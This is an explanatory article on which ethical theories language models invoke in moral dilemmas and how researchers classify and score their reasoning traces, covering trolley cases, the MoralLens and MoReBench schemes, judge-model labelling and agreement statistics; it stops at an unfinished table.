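# The ethical theories language models invoke in moral reasoning, and the verdicts they reach

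## Ethical theories, reasoning traces and verdicts

Large language models are computer programs that reply to text with text, and people now ask them moral questions ranging from small matters of tact to medical decisions. The reply usually contains a verdict, which is the final answer about what to do or whether an act is permissible, and considerations, which are the individual reasons for or against each option. Moral philosophers have long grouped such reasons under a few general theories of right and wrong. Since 2025, a small body of research has used the same grouping to study which theories the models' reasons belong to and how closely those reasons correspond to the verdicts.

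### One dilemma under several theories

Suppose a patient tells his doctor in confidence that he means to injure a former business partner, and the doctor believes him. She can warn someone or keep the secret.

Consequentialists judge her choice by its outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives the test for act consequentialism, the most familiar version: an act is right if and only if the total good for all minus the total bad for all is greater than for any other act available to the agent at the time. For classic utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, the good is pleasure and the bad is pain. A utilitarian doctor would weigh the injury she might prevent against the harm to her patient and the chance that other patients will stop confiding in their doctors. Her promise of secrecy would matter only through its effects. Other consequentialists assess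 rules instead of single acts. They would ask which general rule on confidentiality has the best results, and a doctor who followed that rule might stay silent even when speaking would do more good.

Deontologists deny that outcomes settle whether a choice is right. On the familiar versions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), a choice is right because it conforms to a moral norm, and some choices are forbidden however good their effects. These norms can apply to particular people. Parents have obligations to their own children that strangers do not share, and the doctor may likewise owe her patient confidentiality that a passer-by who overheard him would not. She could therefore say nothing, but she could also decide that her duty of confidentiality never covered planned violence, or that she also has a duty to protect the partner. Immanuel Kant, the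 tradition's central philosopher, would have her ask whether all rational agents could will the principle behind her act as a universal law, and whether she is using anyone merely as a means.

Virtue ethicists put character first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) describes an honest person as someone who doesn't just happen not to cheat, but treats "That would be a lie" as a strong, though perhaps not overriding, reason against saying something. The doctor would ask what a trustworthy and compassionate physician would do in her place. Trustworthiness favors silence, while compassion for the partner favors a warning, so she also needs practical wisdom, which Aristotle called *phronesis*. It includes the ability to see which features of a situation matter most.

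Care ethicists begin with relationships, dependence and need. The theory emerged in the 1980s from the work of the psychologist Carol Gilligan and the philosopher Nel Noddings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* retells Gilligan's best-known example, in which two children considered whether a man named Heinz should steal an overpriced drug to save his sick wife. Jake ranked the right to life above the right to property and concluded that Heinz should steal it. Amy disagreed because prison would leave the wife in a new predicament, and she was sure the druggist would help once someone explained the situation to him. A doctor who thought like Amy might not accept that she has only two options. She would probably keep her patient talking and try to persuade him to accept help, while watching out for the partner's safety. Some philosophers class care as one virtue among others,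 while Virginia Held and Eva Feder Kittay prefer to treat it as a practice. Anyone who sorts a model's reasons therefore has to decide whether "he depends on her" belongs under care or under character.

Two further theories derive morality from agreement. In T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject would disallow it. The test compares complaints one person at a time, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains, so many small complaints cannot add up to outweigh one grave one. The doctor would compare the partner's objection to a rule of absolute secrecy, which might leave him badly hurt, with her patient's objection to a rule that permits warnings. Contractarianism, which goes back to Thomas Hobbes, rests on self-interest instead. The doctor would look for the rule that patients, doctors and the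 public would each benefit from adopting. Some studies of language models give each theory its own category. Philosophers disagree about how to classify contractualism, and on one reading it is a branch of deontology.

These theories share a vocabulary. According to the encyclopedia's entry on virtue ethics, any plausible theory will address rules, consequences and virtues; the theories differ over which of these is basic. For example, if patients might lose trust in their doctor, a utilitarian counts that loss as a bad consequence, a deontologist may see it as a breach of duty, and a virtue ethicist may take it as a sign that the doctor is not trustworthy. Some philosophers even argue that every plausible moral theory can be represented as a form of consequentialism, for instance by counting each violated right as a bad outcome. If they are right, the label "consequentialist" conveys little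 unless the person applying it explains what it excludes.

### What a verdict leaves open

Two imaginary cases show how little an answer reveals without the reasoning behind it. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Acting kills one person and saves five in both cases, yet most people accept turning the trolley and reject pushing the man. The cases derive from a 1967 paper on the ethics of abortion, in which Philippa Foot briefly used the driver of a runaway tram as an analogy. Judith Jarvis Thomson later reworked the example and named the puzzle the trolley problem. As Lillehammer explains in *The Trolley Problem*, the puzzle is what could justify answering the two cases differently when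 the harms are the same.

Utilitarianism is the obvious explanation for a model's reply that the bystander should turn the trolley, but other ethical theories can also support that verdict. Foot approved of steering toward the one worker on grounds of duty. Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* (1985) explains that a driver who fails to turn kills five people rather than merely letting them die, and killing five is worse than killing one. This reasoning does not extend to a bystander, who kills nobody by doing nothing, so some deontologists appeal instead to a right against being used. The bystander does not use the worker on the side track, because the five would survive even if that track were empty, whereas on the footbridge the man's body is what stops the trolley. Liezl van Zyl, in a chapter of Lillehammer's volume, reaches the same verdicts on both cases from virtue ethics.

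A refusal to push does not clearly identify a theory either. It looks like deontology, but a consequentialist who assesses rules can also refuse, if they think a rule against killing the innocent has better results than one with exceptions. Other consequentialists hold that we have a duty not to make the world worse but no matching duty to make it better. The encyclopedia's entry on deontology describes this second view and casts doubt on whether a consistent consequentialist can justify it, but a model's text could still include it.

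People also argue from one theory to opposite verdicts. The Kant scholar Paul Guyer holds that Kant's ethics requires throwing the switch. He reasons that if humanity is always an end, our duty is to preserve as many instances of it as possible, and that leaving the switch alone is as much an action as throwing it. Mahon (2021), in *Murderer At The Switch*, replies that Kant's theory prohibits throwing it. Thomson first thought the bystander could permissibly turn the trolley onto the worker, but she changed her mind. Her later argument, in Oxford University Press's summary, adds the option of turning it onto himself. Morality does not require him to do that, but if he is unwilling to sacrifice himself, he may not sacrifice someone else, and removing the extra option does not make turning the trolley onto the worker any more acceptable. Frances Kamm, who is also not a consequentialist, still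 thinks he may turn it, and Helen Frowe has argued that he must.

Small changes to the case split deontologists further. In a variant called Loop, the side track curves back to the main line, so the five survive only if the trolley hits the one worker and stops. Deontologists who forbid using people must now forbid turning the trolley, while those who ask whether the agent has merely redirected an existing threat can still allow it. Deontologists also disagree about whether to save a larger group over a smaller one. Many would save the larger group out of respect for each additional person, while others would toss a coin. Research on language models often measures how often a model saves the larger of two groups, but a high figure fits both utilitarianism and much of deontology. Research on humans has had a similar problem. In the same volume, Guy Kahane and Jim Everett argue that some of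 the answers psychologists have labelled "utilitarian" have only a tenuous relation to what philosophers mean by the word.

For reasons like these, researchers have moved from counting models' verdicts to examining their reasoning. Earlier work with trolley problems mostly added up models' choices into overall preferences. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, object that a model can reach acceptable decisions through flawed reasoning and then go wrong in new situations. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, use the doctor's dilemma to show what a count of verdicts misses. They describe two models that both judge disclosure justified, but one weighs consequences at every step, while the other starts from a duty-based prohibition, turns to character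 and finishes with costs and benefits. Many dilemmas also have no agreed answer to count against, so *MoReBench* (2025), a collection of 1,000 moral scenarios with scoring criteria written by experts in moral philosophy, scores the reasoning instead. As a check, experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 dilemmas. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within chance, which suggests that the criteria do not favour one conclusion over the other.

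### The texts a study can read

A model's reasons can appear in several places, and it matters which of them a researcher reads. The simplest method is to ask for reasoning in the prompt, though the wording of the request always influences the reasoning it produces. Samway and colleagues told models to think step by step before choosing whom a self-driving car should save. Huang and colleagues prescribed four steps: identify the key moral issue, consider intentions and context, evaluate from multiple perspectives, and integrate these into a judgment. They kept words such as "duties" and "consequences" out of the instructions to avoid suggesting a theory, but they suspect that the phrase "multiple perspectives" may have encouraged models to weigh costs and benefits somewhat.

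Other models need no such request because their developers have used reinforcement learning (a method that rewards successful outputs) to train them to deliberate at length before they answer. Samway and colleagues asked these models only for a decision and read the deliberation that came with it. The term "reasoning trace" covers both this text and the prompted kind, since a model writes either one before its verdict.

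Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reveal the actual reasoning trace, but the makers of closed models such as OpenAI's GPT series tend to show a generated summary instead. *MoReBench* accepts these summaries as a kind of self-report when the trace is unavailable, but warns that summaries and traces are not strictly comparable. This caution seems right, because a summary may omit or reword a consideration, and either change could alter which theory the text appears to invoke. *MoReBench* scores the final answer separately, because it may contain reasons that are not in the trace.

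A post-hoc explanation is the justification a model gives after stating its verdict. Researchers obtain one by asking the model for its verdict first and then its reasons. The written explanation cannot have helped produce the verdict, because the verdict came first. A reasoning trace is written before the verdict and could help produce it, although there are serious doubts about how often it does.

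Finally, a researcher can ask the model which ethical theory it applied. The answer is a self-label, and it may differ from the invoked theory, which is the theory to which a classifier assigns the considerations in the text. (The classifier may be a person, but in this research it is usually a second language model.) For example, a model could call its reasoning utilitarian after writing several paragraphs about promises and rights. The invoked theory also may not be what produced the verdict, because it describes only the written reasons. Experiments are needed to determine how those reasons are connected to the decision.

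These distinctions raise three questions: which theories models invoke in which dilemmas, whether the text before a verdict leans toward different theories from the explanation after it, and whether the invoked theory predicts the verdict. Trolley cases complicate the third question. Several theories recommend turning the trolley, and deontologists alone give every possible answer about it, so even a model that faithfully followed its stated reasons might show only a loose connection between theory and verdict.

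## Sorting considerations by ethical theory

Counting how often a model reasons like a utilitarian requires first deciding which reasons are utilitarian. Researchers usually do this in advance with a fixed list of categories. MoralLens, a list by Samway and colleagues, is worth examining closely because it sorts individual considerations and defines each category.

They built it for dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed, the car is about to kill one of two people or groups, and the model must say whom the car should save. The 640 short scenarios follow the Moral Machine, an online experiment that gathered over 40 million human judgments about such crashes. They vary the gender, age, social status and fitness of the people at risk. Someone might be described as a doctor, an executive, a criminal, a homeless person, an athlete or a "large person", for example, and any of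 these details can be left out. Each group has between one and five members, so the model may have to choose between a girl and five elderly women.

Samway and colleagues identified 16 common considerations by reading about 100 responses from a variety of models, and assigned eight to each of two ethical theories. A judge model (a language model that classifies text) then labels the reasoning in each response with every consideration it finds, or with "Other" if none clearly applies.

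| Filed as consequentialist | Favors | Filed as deontological | Favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max Number of Lives | the choice that saves the most lives | Egalitarianism | the choice that treats everyone as morally equal |
| Max Life Length | whoever would live longer | Pick Randomly | a random choice, since all options are equally valid |
| Max Future Contribution | whoever could contribute most to society | Save the Vulnerable | whoever is more vulnerable |
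| Max Past Contribution | whoever has already contributed most | Save the Underprivileged | whoever comes from a disadvantaged background |
| Max Dependents | whoever has more people depending on them | Retributive Justice | the innocent over serious wrongdoers |
| Max Inspiration | whoever's survival would inspire others most | Appeal to Law | the choice that fits existing law |
| Save the Strong | whoever is stronger and likelier to survive | Animal Rights | the well-being of animals |
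| Max Hope | the weaker one, so that all have a better chance of surviving | Favor Humans | humans over animals, because of their moral status |

Because nobody in these car-crash vignettes has made a promise or confided a secret, the list has no entry for promises, honesty or consent. It also omits the idea that an act can be forbidden however much good it would do, which many deontologists consider central. The deontological half is mostly about fairness among possible victims, so a high deontological score here means something narrower than it would in the case of the doctor and her patient's secret.

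### Labels that could move

Several of the 16 considerations could be classified under the other theory. Max Past Contribution is the clearest case. It counts as consequentialist, but outcomes lie in the future, and a retired surgeon's past operations will not save anyone else. Rescuing her because of them sounds like giving her what she deserves. Retributive Justice also looks back at what people deserve, yet it counts as deontological, so a good record falls under consequentialism and a bad record under deontology. A consequentialist could reply that rewarding past service encourages more of it. But punishing wrongdoing may discourage wrongdoing, so the same argument would make Retributive Justice consequentialist too.

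Whether a consideration is classed as consequentialist or deontological can reverse a response's score. Samway and colleagues quote a response in which a model chose two men over two boys because the men had probably contributed more to society already and, it oddly claimed, had a longer life expectancy. The judge model assigned one label, Max Past Contribution, which is classed as consequentialist. The consequentialist-deontological gap, which is the share of consequentialist considerations minus the share of deontological ones, is therefore +1, the highest possible. If the label were classed as deontological, the gap would be -1, the lowest possible. If the judge had also assigned Max Life Length, as the remark about life expectancy seems to warrant, reclassifying Max Past Contribution would only have lowered the gap from +1 to 0. Reclassifying a label changes the score most when it is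 the response's only label.

Egalitarianism is harder to place because utilitarianism is also egalitarian in one sense. *MoReBench* defines Benthamite utilitarianism partly by the requirement that each person's welfare count equally, regardless of personal ties or social status. In another of the printed responses, a model had to choose between two criminals and two women. It explicitly took a utilitarian perspective and concluded that the decision was essentially random because both groups had two members. The judge model labelled this Egalitarianism and Pick Randomly, which gives a score of -1. But a utilitarian can also reason this way, since when two outcomes are equally good, either choice is permissible and can be made at random. This scoring would therefore make a utilitarian who cared only about the number of lives look deontological whenever the groups were the same size.

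Other egalitarian reasons really are deontological. Someone might refuse to compare the worth of a doctor and a homeless man because each has a dignity that rules out comparison. The label covers both this person, who isn't adding up welfare, and someone who adds it up giving everyone equal weight.

Save the Vulnerable could also fit at least three other theories. A care ethicist would see a person in need. A contractualist might think that the most vulnerable person has the strongest complaint against being passed over. Some consequentialists give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. In one response, a model favored two homeless people over two executives, partly because homeless people may lack the resources to recover from an injury. The judge gave the response four labels, all deontological, although the point about recovery is at least partly a prediction about consequences.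 The scheme can separate such reasons when a text is explicit enough. Max Hope, for example, also favors the weaker person, but it counts as consequentialist because the aim is for everyone to survive.

Samway and colleagues acknowledge that some considerations could belong to either theory, or to one they did not study, depending on the context. They add that what they call consequentialism is often just act utilitarianism, and that their list may miss virtue ethics, care ethics and non-Western traditions.

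### Longer and shorter lists

One way to reduce such misfits is to list more theories. *MoReBench* has five: Kantian deontology, Benthamite act utilitarianism, Aristotelian virtue ethics, Scanlonian contractualism and Gauthierian contractarianism. These are narrower than "deontology" or "consequentialism" in general. The benchmark uses them to test how well a model reasons by an assigned theory. In a set of 150 scenarios, 30 for each theory, the model receives a definition of one theory and has to reason by it, and its response is graded against experts' criteria. Huang and colleagues borrowed the five for a different purpose, to sort reasoning that models produce without such instructions. Their classifier splits exactly 100 points among the five theories at every step.

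The five definitions overlap. The Kantian one includes duties to obey the law, develop one's talents and moral character, and promote other people's happiness. "This would make her happier" could therefore receive Kantian points as well as utilitarian ones, and "I would become a better person" could be Kantian or Aristotelian. Splitting points handles this overlap better than assigning each consideration to one theory. But a 50-50 split could mean either that the text contains two different reasons or that it contains one reason the classifier cannot place.

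The five theories do not include care ethics. Suppose a model advises a woman to stay with her sick father because he depends on her. The 100 points must still be assigned to the five theories, perhaps to Kantian duty, to the virtue of compassion, or to contractualism because the father's complaint would be the gravest. The results would show no care-based reasoning, however often the model reasoned this way.

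Some schemes are narrower still. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) covers only deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. It suggests that virtue ethics fits emotional reasoning best, so the advice about the father would probably be classified as virtue ethics. *Where Paths Split* (2026) uses a prompt that requires the model to give its verdict and then a one-sentence justification that begins by naming either deontology or utilitarianism. A model that follows this prompt cannot name care or virtue as its main theory, even if that was the basis for its verdict.

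Other researchers include care ethics as a category. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, asked models to label their own reasoning as utilitarian, deontological, virtue ethics, care ethics, contractualist or other. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, used a judge model to score reasoning in six languages for ten frameworks: utilitarianism, deontology, virtue ethics, care ethics, egoism, social contract theory, rights-based ethics, moral relativism, divine command theory and natural law. Care was a consistent secondary theme in all six languages. Without a care category, the judge model would have had to assign that reasoning to other theories or leave it out.

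A longer list can distort the results too. Farid and colleagues separate rights-based ethics from deontology, though many philosophers treat respect for rights as a deontological idea, but they keep utilitarianism as a single category. If a text scores 40% utilitarian, 35% deontological and 25% rights-based, utilitarianism comes first, but combining the other two categories would put them ahead with 60%. Which theory "dominates" therefore depends partly on how finely the researchers divide its rivals. Moral relativism fits the list poorly for a different reason: it is a claim about whether moral truths are absolute, not a rival to utilitarianism in explaining which acts are right.

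Another approach is to classify types of reason, with less attention to theories. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) began with 17 codes for medical triage, such as saving more lives or preserving quality of life. A judge model marks each code as absent, mentioned but not acted on, or mentioned and acted on, then picks the one that most drives the decision. The researchers had to add six codes for everyday dilemmas and questions about social bias, which shows how closely such lists depend on the cases. One of the new codes combines preventing harm, protecting well-being and care-based ethics. It would apply to the advice about the sick father, but also to a good deal of utilitarian reasoning.

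The table below applies each scheme to a single reason, "he depends on her", offered for saving or helping one person rather than another. The last column is an inference from the published categories.

| Scheme | Categories | Where "he depends on her" would probably go |
|---|---|---|
| *Where Paths Split* | deontology, utilitarianism | one of these two |
| Samway and colleagues | 16 considerations under consequentialism and deontology | consequentialism, as Max Dependents |
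| *Incoherent by Design?* | deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics | virtue ethics |
| Huang and colleagues | the five theories of *MoReBench* | divided among several of the five |
| Madur | five theories, including care, and "other" | care ethics |
| Farid and colleagues | ten frameworks, including care | care ethics |
| *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* | 23 types of reason | harm, care and safety |

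Even schemes that share a category can define it differently. Madur's list of cue words, compiled as a rough check on whether models' labels matched their reasoning, counts "dependents" and words beginning "vulnerab" toward care ethics. Samway and colleagues classify having dependents as a consequentialist consideration and vulnerability as a deontological one. ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 moral test questions that Farid and colleagues translated for their study, groups impartial treatment and what people deserve under a separate heading, "justice". Egalitarianism and Max Past Contribution, which are in opposite columns of MoralLens, would both fit there.

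One answer Madur prints shows how a short text can fit more than one category. In the scenario, an unemployed parent steals from a supermarket to feed children who have not eaten for two days. The model DeepSeek-V3.1 judged the theft permissible and referred to the parent's primary moral duty to care for vulnerable children. Madur counts "duty" as a deontological cue and "vulnerable" as a care cue. A philosopher might well say that the sentence describes a duty of care and that the two labels are compatible.

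### Duties recast as outcomes

Even with better lists, considerations would be hard to sort because the theories share much of their vocabulary. A doctor who says "physicians must keep confidences" could be stating a Kantian duty or a rule that rule consequentialists endorse for its results. Researchers also disagree on where to put rule consequentialism. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) lists it separately in its overview of ethical systems and describes it as a combination of utilitarianism and deontology. Most of the schemes above have no such category, and a classifier given only the doctor's rule will probably label that rule deontological.

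Outcomes also matter to many deontologists. Threshold deontologists believe that a duty holds until respecting it would have catastrophic consequences. A doctor with this view might keep a patient's secret if he planned to break someone's arm, but reveal it if he planned to poison a reservoir. In the second case, most of her reasoning could be about how many people he would be likely to harm. A classifier might label that reasoning overwhelmingly consequentialist, even though she would have kept the secret if only a few people had been at risk.

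Some philosophers represent every plausible moral theory as a form of consequentialism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains how. Consequentialists can count anything as good or bad when they rank outcomes, not only pleasure and pain. They can also define an act's outcome as everything that would be the case if someone performed it, including the fact that the act broke a promise. A consequentialist can then treat a broken promise as bad in itself, and condemn breaking it even when doing so makes nobody less happy.

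This still doesn't match what most people believe about promises. Suppose Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. Most people think he shouldn't, but if broken promises are simply bad, two are worse than one, and he should. Consequentializers usually respond by making the ranking of outcomes depend on who is acting. They say Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he should rank the outcome in which he keeps his word above the one in which Bert and Carl keep theirs, while a bystander has no reason to share that preference.

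The general recipe is known as the Footian Procedure, after Philippa Foot. It joins two claims:

1. An act is permissible if and only if no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome.
2. No available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome if and only if the act has feature F.

F stands for whatever the original theory says makes acts right. For a Kantian, it could be showing proper respect for humanity. Together the claims imply that an act is permissible if and only if it shows that respect, so the new theory gives the same verdicts as the old one in every possible case. One can also do the reverse and "Kantianize" utilitarianism, just by assuming that an act shows proper respect for humanity if and only if it maximizes happiness.

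The procedure may not work for every theory. Suppose a theory holds that act A is morally better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. If rankings of outcomes cannot run in a circle, no ranking can reproduce the theory. Campbell Brown has argued that consequentialists also cannot accommodate dilemmas in which every available act is wrong. James Dreier considers theories with such dilemmas implausible, so he sees no need to reproduce them.

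Dreier argues that if every plausible theory of duty has a consequentialist counterpart that always gives the same verdicts, the two are one theory in different notation, much as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are one temperature. The distinction between consequentialism and its rivals would then be empty. If he is right, a study that finds a model 60% consequentialist describes the model's vocabulary, not which of two rival moralities it favors.

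### How much a classifier needs

Researchers can sort reasons by ethical theory without settling which theory is true, or even whether the theories are ultimately distinct. They only need to recognize different types of reason, such as "five people will live" and "I gave my word". Someone who counts a broken promise as a bad outcome can still tell these two reasons apart.

The literature on consequentializing supports this reply. Theories that agree on every verdict can explain those verdicts differently. A religious utilitarian may think that an act is right because God wills it, and that God wills us to maximize happiness. A secular utilitarian will approve of the same acts without mentioning God. A reader could tell them apart only by their written reasons. Some philosophers consequentialize a theory only so that they can apply the mathematics of decision-making under uncertainty to duties.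 As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this can preserve a theory's verdicts while misrepresenting or obscuring its explanation of them. Consequentializing is therefore a serious problem for inferring a model's theory from its verdicts, but a much smaller one for classifying its written reasons.

The reply is weaker for the borderline labels, because many reasons are compatible with more than one theory. "She is more vulnerable" doesn't explain why vulnerability matters, so labeling it deontological adds a claim that the sentence doesn't contain. A classifier would have firmer grounds for that label if the model also wrote that it would save her even if more people died as a result. If it wrote instead that she had the most to gain from a rescue, the consequentialist label would fit better. Most of the responses that Samway and colleagues print are a few sentences long and seldom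 include this kind of detail.

A count of considerations is more reliable than a count of theories, and some theory labels are more reliable than others. Max Number of Lives is a fairly reliable sign of attention to outcomes, although many deontologists would also save the larger group. The labels for Max Past Contribution, Egalitarianism and Save the Vulnerable are much less reliable. Researchers can check how much the labels affect the results by publishing the counts for each consideration and recalculating the theory totals with the doubtful considerations reassigned or left out. A lean toward one theory that persists under every reasonable assignment is probably a feature of the model's reasoning, but one that reverses when Egalitarianism is reassigned may only reflect how the researchers classified that consideration.

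## Scoring a trace

Scoring a trace means deciding which categories it fits and turning those decisions into numbers. Samway and colleagues collected 425,600 responses, too many to label by hand, so they had a judge model label them. Huang and colleagues had a different judge model divide points among theories, and Madur wrote a short program that counts words. The three methods can score the same paragraph differently.

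### Labels in order of relevance

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge that applied the MoralLens list of considerations. For each response, it received the model's reasoning and the list, with a one-line description of each consideration, but not the model's decision. It wrote a brief analysis, then named every consideration it had found, starting with the most relevant. It used the same prompt for reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations, so a difference between their scores cannot come from the judge's instructions.

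The first label gets a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. If C is the total weight of the consequentialist labels and D the total weight of the deontological ones, then:

consequentialist-deontological gap = (C − D) / (C + D)

Suppose the judge returns "Max Number of Lives; Egalitarianism; Save the Vulnerable". Only the first label is consequentialist, so C is 1 and D is 1/2 + 1/3, or 5/6. The gap is 1/11, about +0.09, and the response counts as slightly consequentialist. With equal weights, C would still be 1 but D would be 2, giving a gap of −0.33, and the same response would count as deontological.

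Samway and colleagues compared five ways of counting. Four of them give different results for this example:

| Weighting | Consequentialist share | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Every label counts equally | 1/3 | −0.33 |
| First label gets half, the others share the rest | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3 (the one they chose) | 6/11 | +0.09 |
| Only the first label counts | 1 | +1 |

The fifth way also weights the labels within a response equally, but it gives every response the same total weight. This matters when researchers combine many responses. If a second response has the single label Max Number of Lives, the two responses together contain two consequentialist and two deontological labels, so counting every label equally gives a gap of 0. Weighting the responses equally raises the gap to +0.33, because the first response, with three labels, no longer counts three times as much as the second.

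They chose the 1, 1/2, 1/3 weights because the prompt asked for labels in order of relevance. That is a fair reason to give the first label more weight, but it does not show that the second consideration mattered half as much as the first. The average response received 1.72 labels, so three-label cases like this one are not typical. With one label, the choice of weights does not affect the response's own score. With two labels from opposite theories, equal weights always give 0, while the chosen weights give +0.33 or −0.33 depending only on which label the judge lists first.

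Verdicts are easier to score, because the model has to answer "A" or "B" and no judge has to interpret it. The larger-group rate covers only dilemmas with unequal groups. Samway and colleagues describe it as how often a model saves the larger group, and calculate it as the number of people saved divided by the most the model could have saved. A model that always saves the smaller group is supposed to score 0, which works only if the calculation counts extra lives:

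larger-group rate = extra lives saved / extra lives the model could have saved

"Extra" lives are those beyond the size of the smaller group. The two descriptions can give different scores. Suppose a model saves five people over one in one dilemma, but one person over two in another. It has saved the larger group half the time, a score of 0.5, but four of the five available extra lives, a score of 0.8. On either reading, a model that chose at random would score about 0.5, as would one that always answered "A", because the dilemmas appear in both orders. A rate of 0.5 therefore indicates no preference for larger groups, and a rate near 0 would indicate a preference for smaller ones.

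### One hundred points per step

Huang and colleagues used OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B as a judge to split 100 points among five theories at each step of a trace. The theory with the most points is the step's dominant theory. The switch rate is how often the dominant theory changes from one step to the next.

One example is GPT-5's reasoning about whether a famous singer should always give fans half-price tickets. The second step was that the singer probably wanted to reward loyalty, but that the discount would leave less money for staff and production. The judge gave this step 25 points for deontology, 30 for utilitarianism, 15 for virtue ethics, 20 for contractualism and 10 for contractarianism, so utilitarianism was dominant with less than a third of the points.

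Such narrow leads are common. Across 14,384 steps, the dominant theory's median score was 35. It scored more than 40 points in 19.2% of steps and more than half the points in 8.1%. One step in a trace about a workplace bonus was split 33/34/33/0/0, so utilitarianism was dominant by one point. Researchers who report only dominant theories treat this step the same as one in which utilitarianism received 90 points.

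The judge also has no option to mark a step as using no theory. In another trace, Qwen2.5-72B discussed whether someone could refuse to fetch chocolate because it was Hershey's. Its second step noted that one person wanted a snack, that the other might have a personal preference, and that the setting was casual. The step contains no visible ethical theory, and the judge gave all five theories 20 points each. Contractualism led in the steps before and after, yet Huang and colleagues present the trace as changing theory at every step. The tie must have been resolved in favor of another theory, which created an apparent change going into the second step and another coming out of it.

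Another limitation of a fixed 100-point total is that it shows which theory has the larger share of the reasoning, but not how strongly the reasoning appeals to each. If a text appeals strongly and equally to duty and outcomes, each can get at most 50 points. In a separate check with broader categories, Huang and colleagues scored each theory independently from 0 to 100. GPT-5's third steps averaged 76.2 for consequentialism and 68.1 for deontology, which would be impossible with a fixed total of 100.

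### Counting words

Madur's program scores a trace by counting cue words for five theories, without using a judge. It accepts traces of at least 50 characters and converts them to lower case before counting. "Greatest good", "net benefit" and "outcome" count as utilitarian, for example, while "categorical imperative", "dignity" and "mere means" count as deontological. The program assigns each trace to the theory with the most hits. It breaks ties by choosing whichever theory comes first in its dictionary, and it drops traces that contain no cues.

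This method costs almost nothing, always gives the same text the same label, and lets anyone see exactly why a trace received its label. But Madur warns that nobody has validated it against hand-coded texts.

Its most obvious weakness is that it misses reasons given in plain language. A model can write about respecting a person's autonomy without using any word on the list. Only 25 of the 286 traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 contained a cue, compared with all 298 from DeepSeek-V3.1. Length probably explains part of this difference, since Claude used an average of 33 reasoning tokens (the word fragments that models process) per answer and DeepSeek used 912. The 25 traces that remain are an unusual sample of Claude's reasoning because they use textbook vocabulary.

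The program also counts theories that a model mentions only to reject. Qwen3.5 refused to push the stranger off the footbridge "regardless of the consequentialist benefit of saving five workers", and "consequentialist" is a utilitarian cue. Qwen also wrote "merely as a means", but the deontological cues "regardless of consequences" and "mere means" don't match its wording. GPT-5.5 also refused, on the principle that it is wrong to kill an innocent person as a means to "a good outcome", and "outcome" is another utilitarian cue. Madur ran the program on traces, not on these answers, but it would classify both as utilitarian even though both reject the utilitarian verdict on principle.

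Smaller errors come from counting cues inside longer words. The virtue ethics list includes "courage", which is part of "encourage" and "discourage", so a trace containing the phrase "encourage theft" gets a point for virtue ethics. Matching whole words would fix this, but recognizing that a model has rejected a theory would require a program that can interpret sentences, which is the main reason to use a judge model.

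### How closely the judges match people

To check their judge, Samway and colleagues had two graduate students in machine learning label some of the responses by hand. One labeled 64 and the other labeled eight of them. The judge's overall F1 score against the students' labels was 0.820.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. Precision is the share of the judge's labels that the student also chose, here 0.845, and recall is the share of the student's labels that the judge found, here 0.859. The reported F1 is lower than either figure, presumably because it averages the scores of individual responses. If the judge answers "Max Number of Lives; Egalitarianism" and the student answers "Egalitarianism; Save the Vulnerable", then precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5.

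An F1 of 0.820 is good for a task with 16 overlapping labels, but F1 does not measure the accuracy of the gap. In the example just given, the judge's labels produce a gap of +0.33 and the student's produce −1. If the judge had instead confused two deontological labels, F1 would have fallen just as much, but the gap would not have changed. In one printed response, a model chose two men over two criminals to protect innocent life, and the judge listed Retributive Justice and Pick Randomly, although nothing in the text suggests a random choice. Both labels are deontological, so the gap is −1 with or without the mistake. F1 also normally ignores the order of the labels, which determines their weights.

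The two students agreed closely with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.808, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This figure comes from the eight responses that both students rated, so a different judgment on one or two of them could have changed it considerably. It doesn't measure the students' agreement with the judge.

At 1.72 labels per response, the 64 sampled responses contain about 110 labels, so the rarer of the 16 considerations may have appeared once or not at all. All the responses were reasoning that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote before deciding. The check therefore provides no direct evidence about the judge's accuracy on post-hoc explanations, or on the much longer traces of models trained to deliberate.

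Huang and colleagues asked three graduate research assistants with some training in moral philosophy or ethics to divide 100 points themselves. Each scored 30 steps, 20 of which all three had in common. The mean cosine similarity between their scores and the judge's was 0.859. Cosine similarity treats each set of five scores as an arrow and measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction:

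cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₅b₅) / (length of a × length of b)

Each arrow's length is the square root of the sum of its squared scores. The similarity between two splits ranges from 0, when they have no theory in common, to 1, when they are identical. It can't be negative because points can't be negative.

High values such as 0.859 don't necessarily show close agreement, because they are easy to reach when both sides spread their points fairly evenly. As a test, the table compares the judge's scores for the step about the singer, 25/30/15/20/10, with those of three invented raters. The last column repeats the calculation after subtracting 20 from every score, so that it measures only departures from an even split.

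| Invented rater's scores | Cosine similarity | After subtracting 20 |
|---|---|---|
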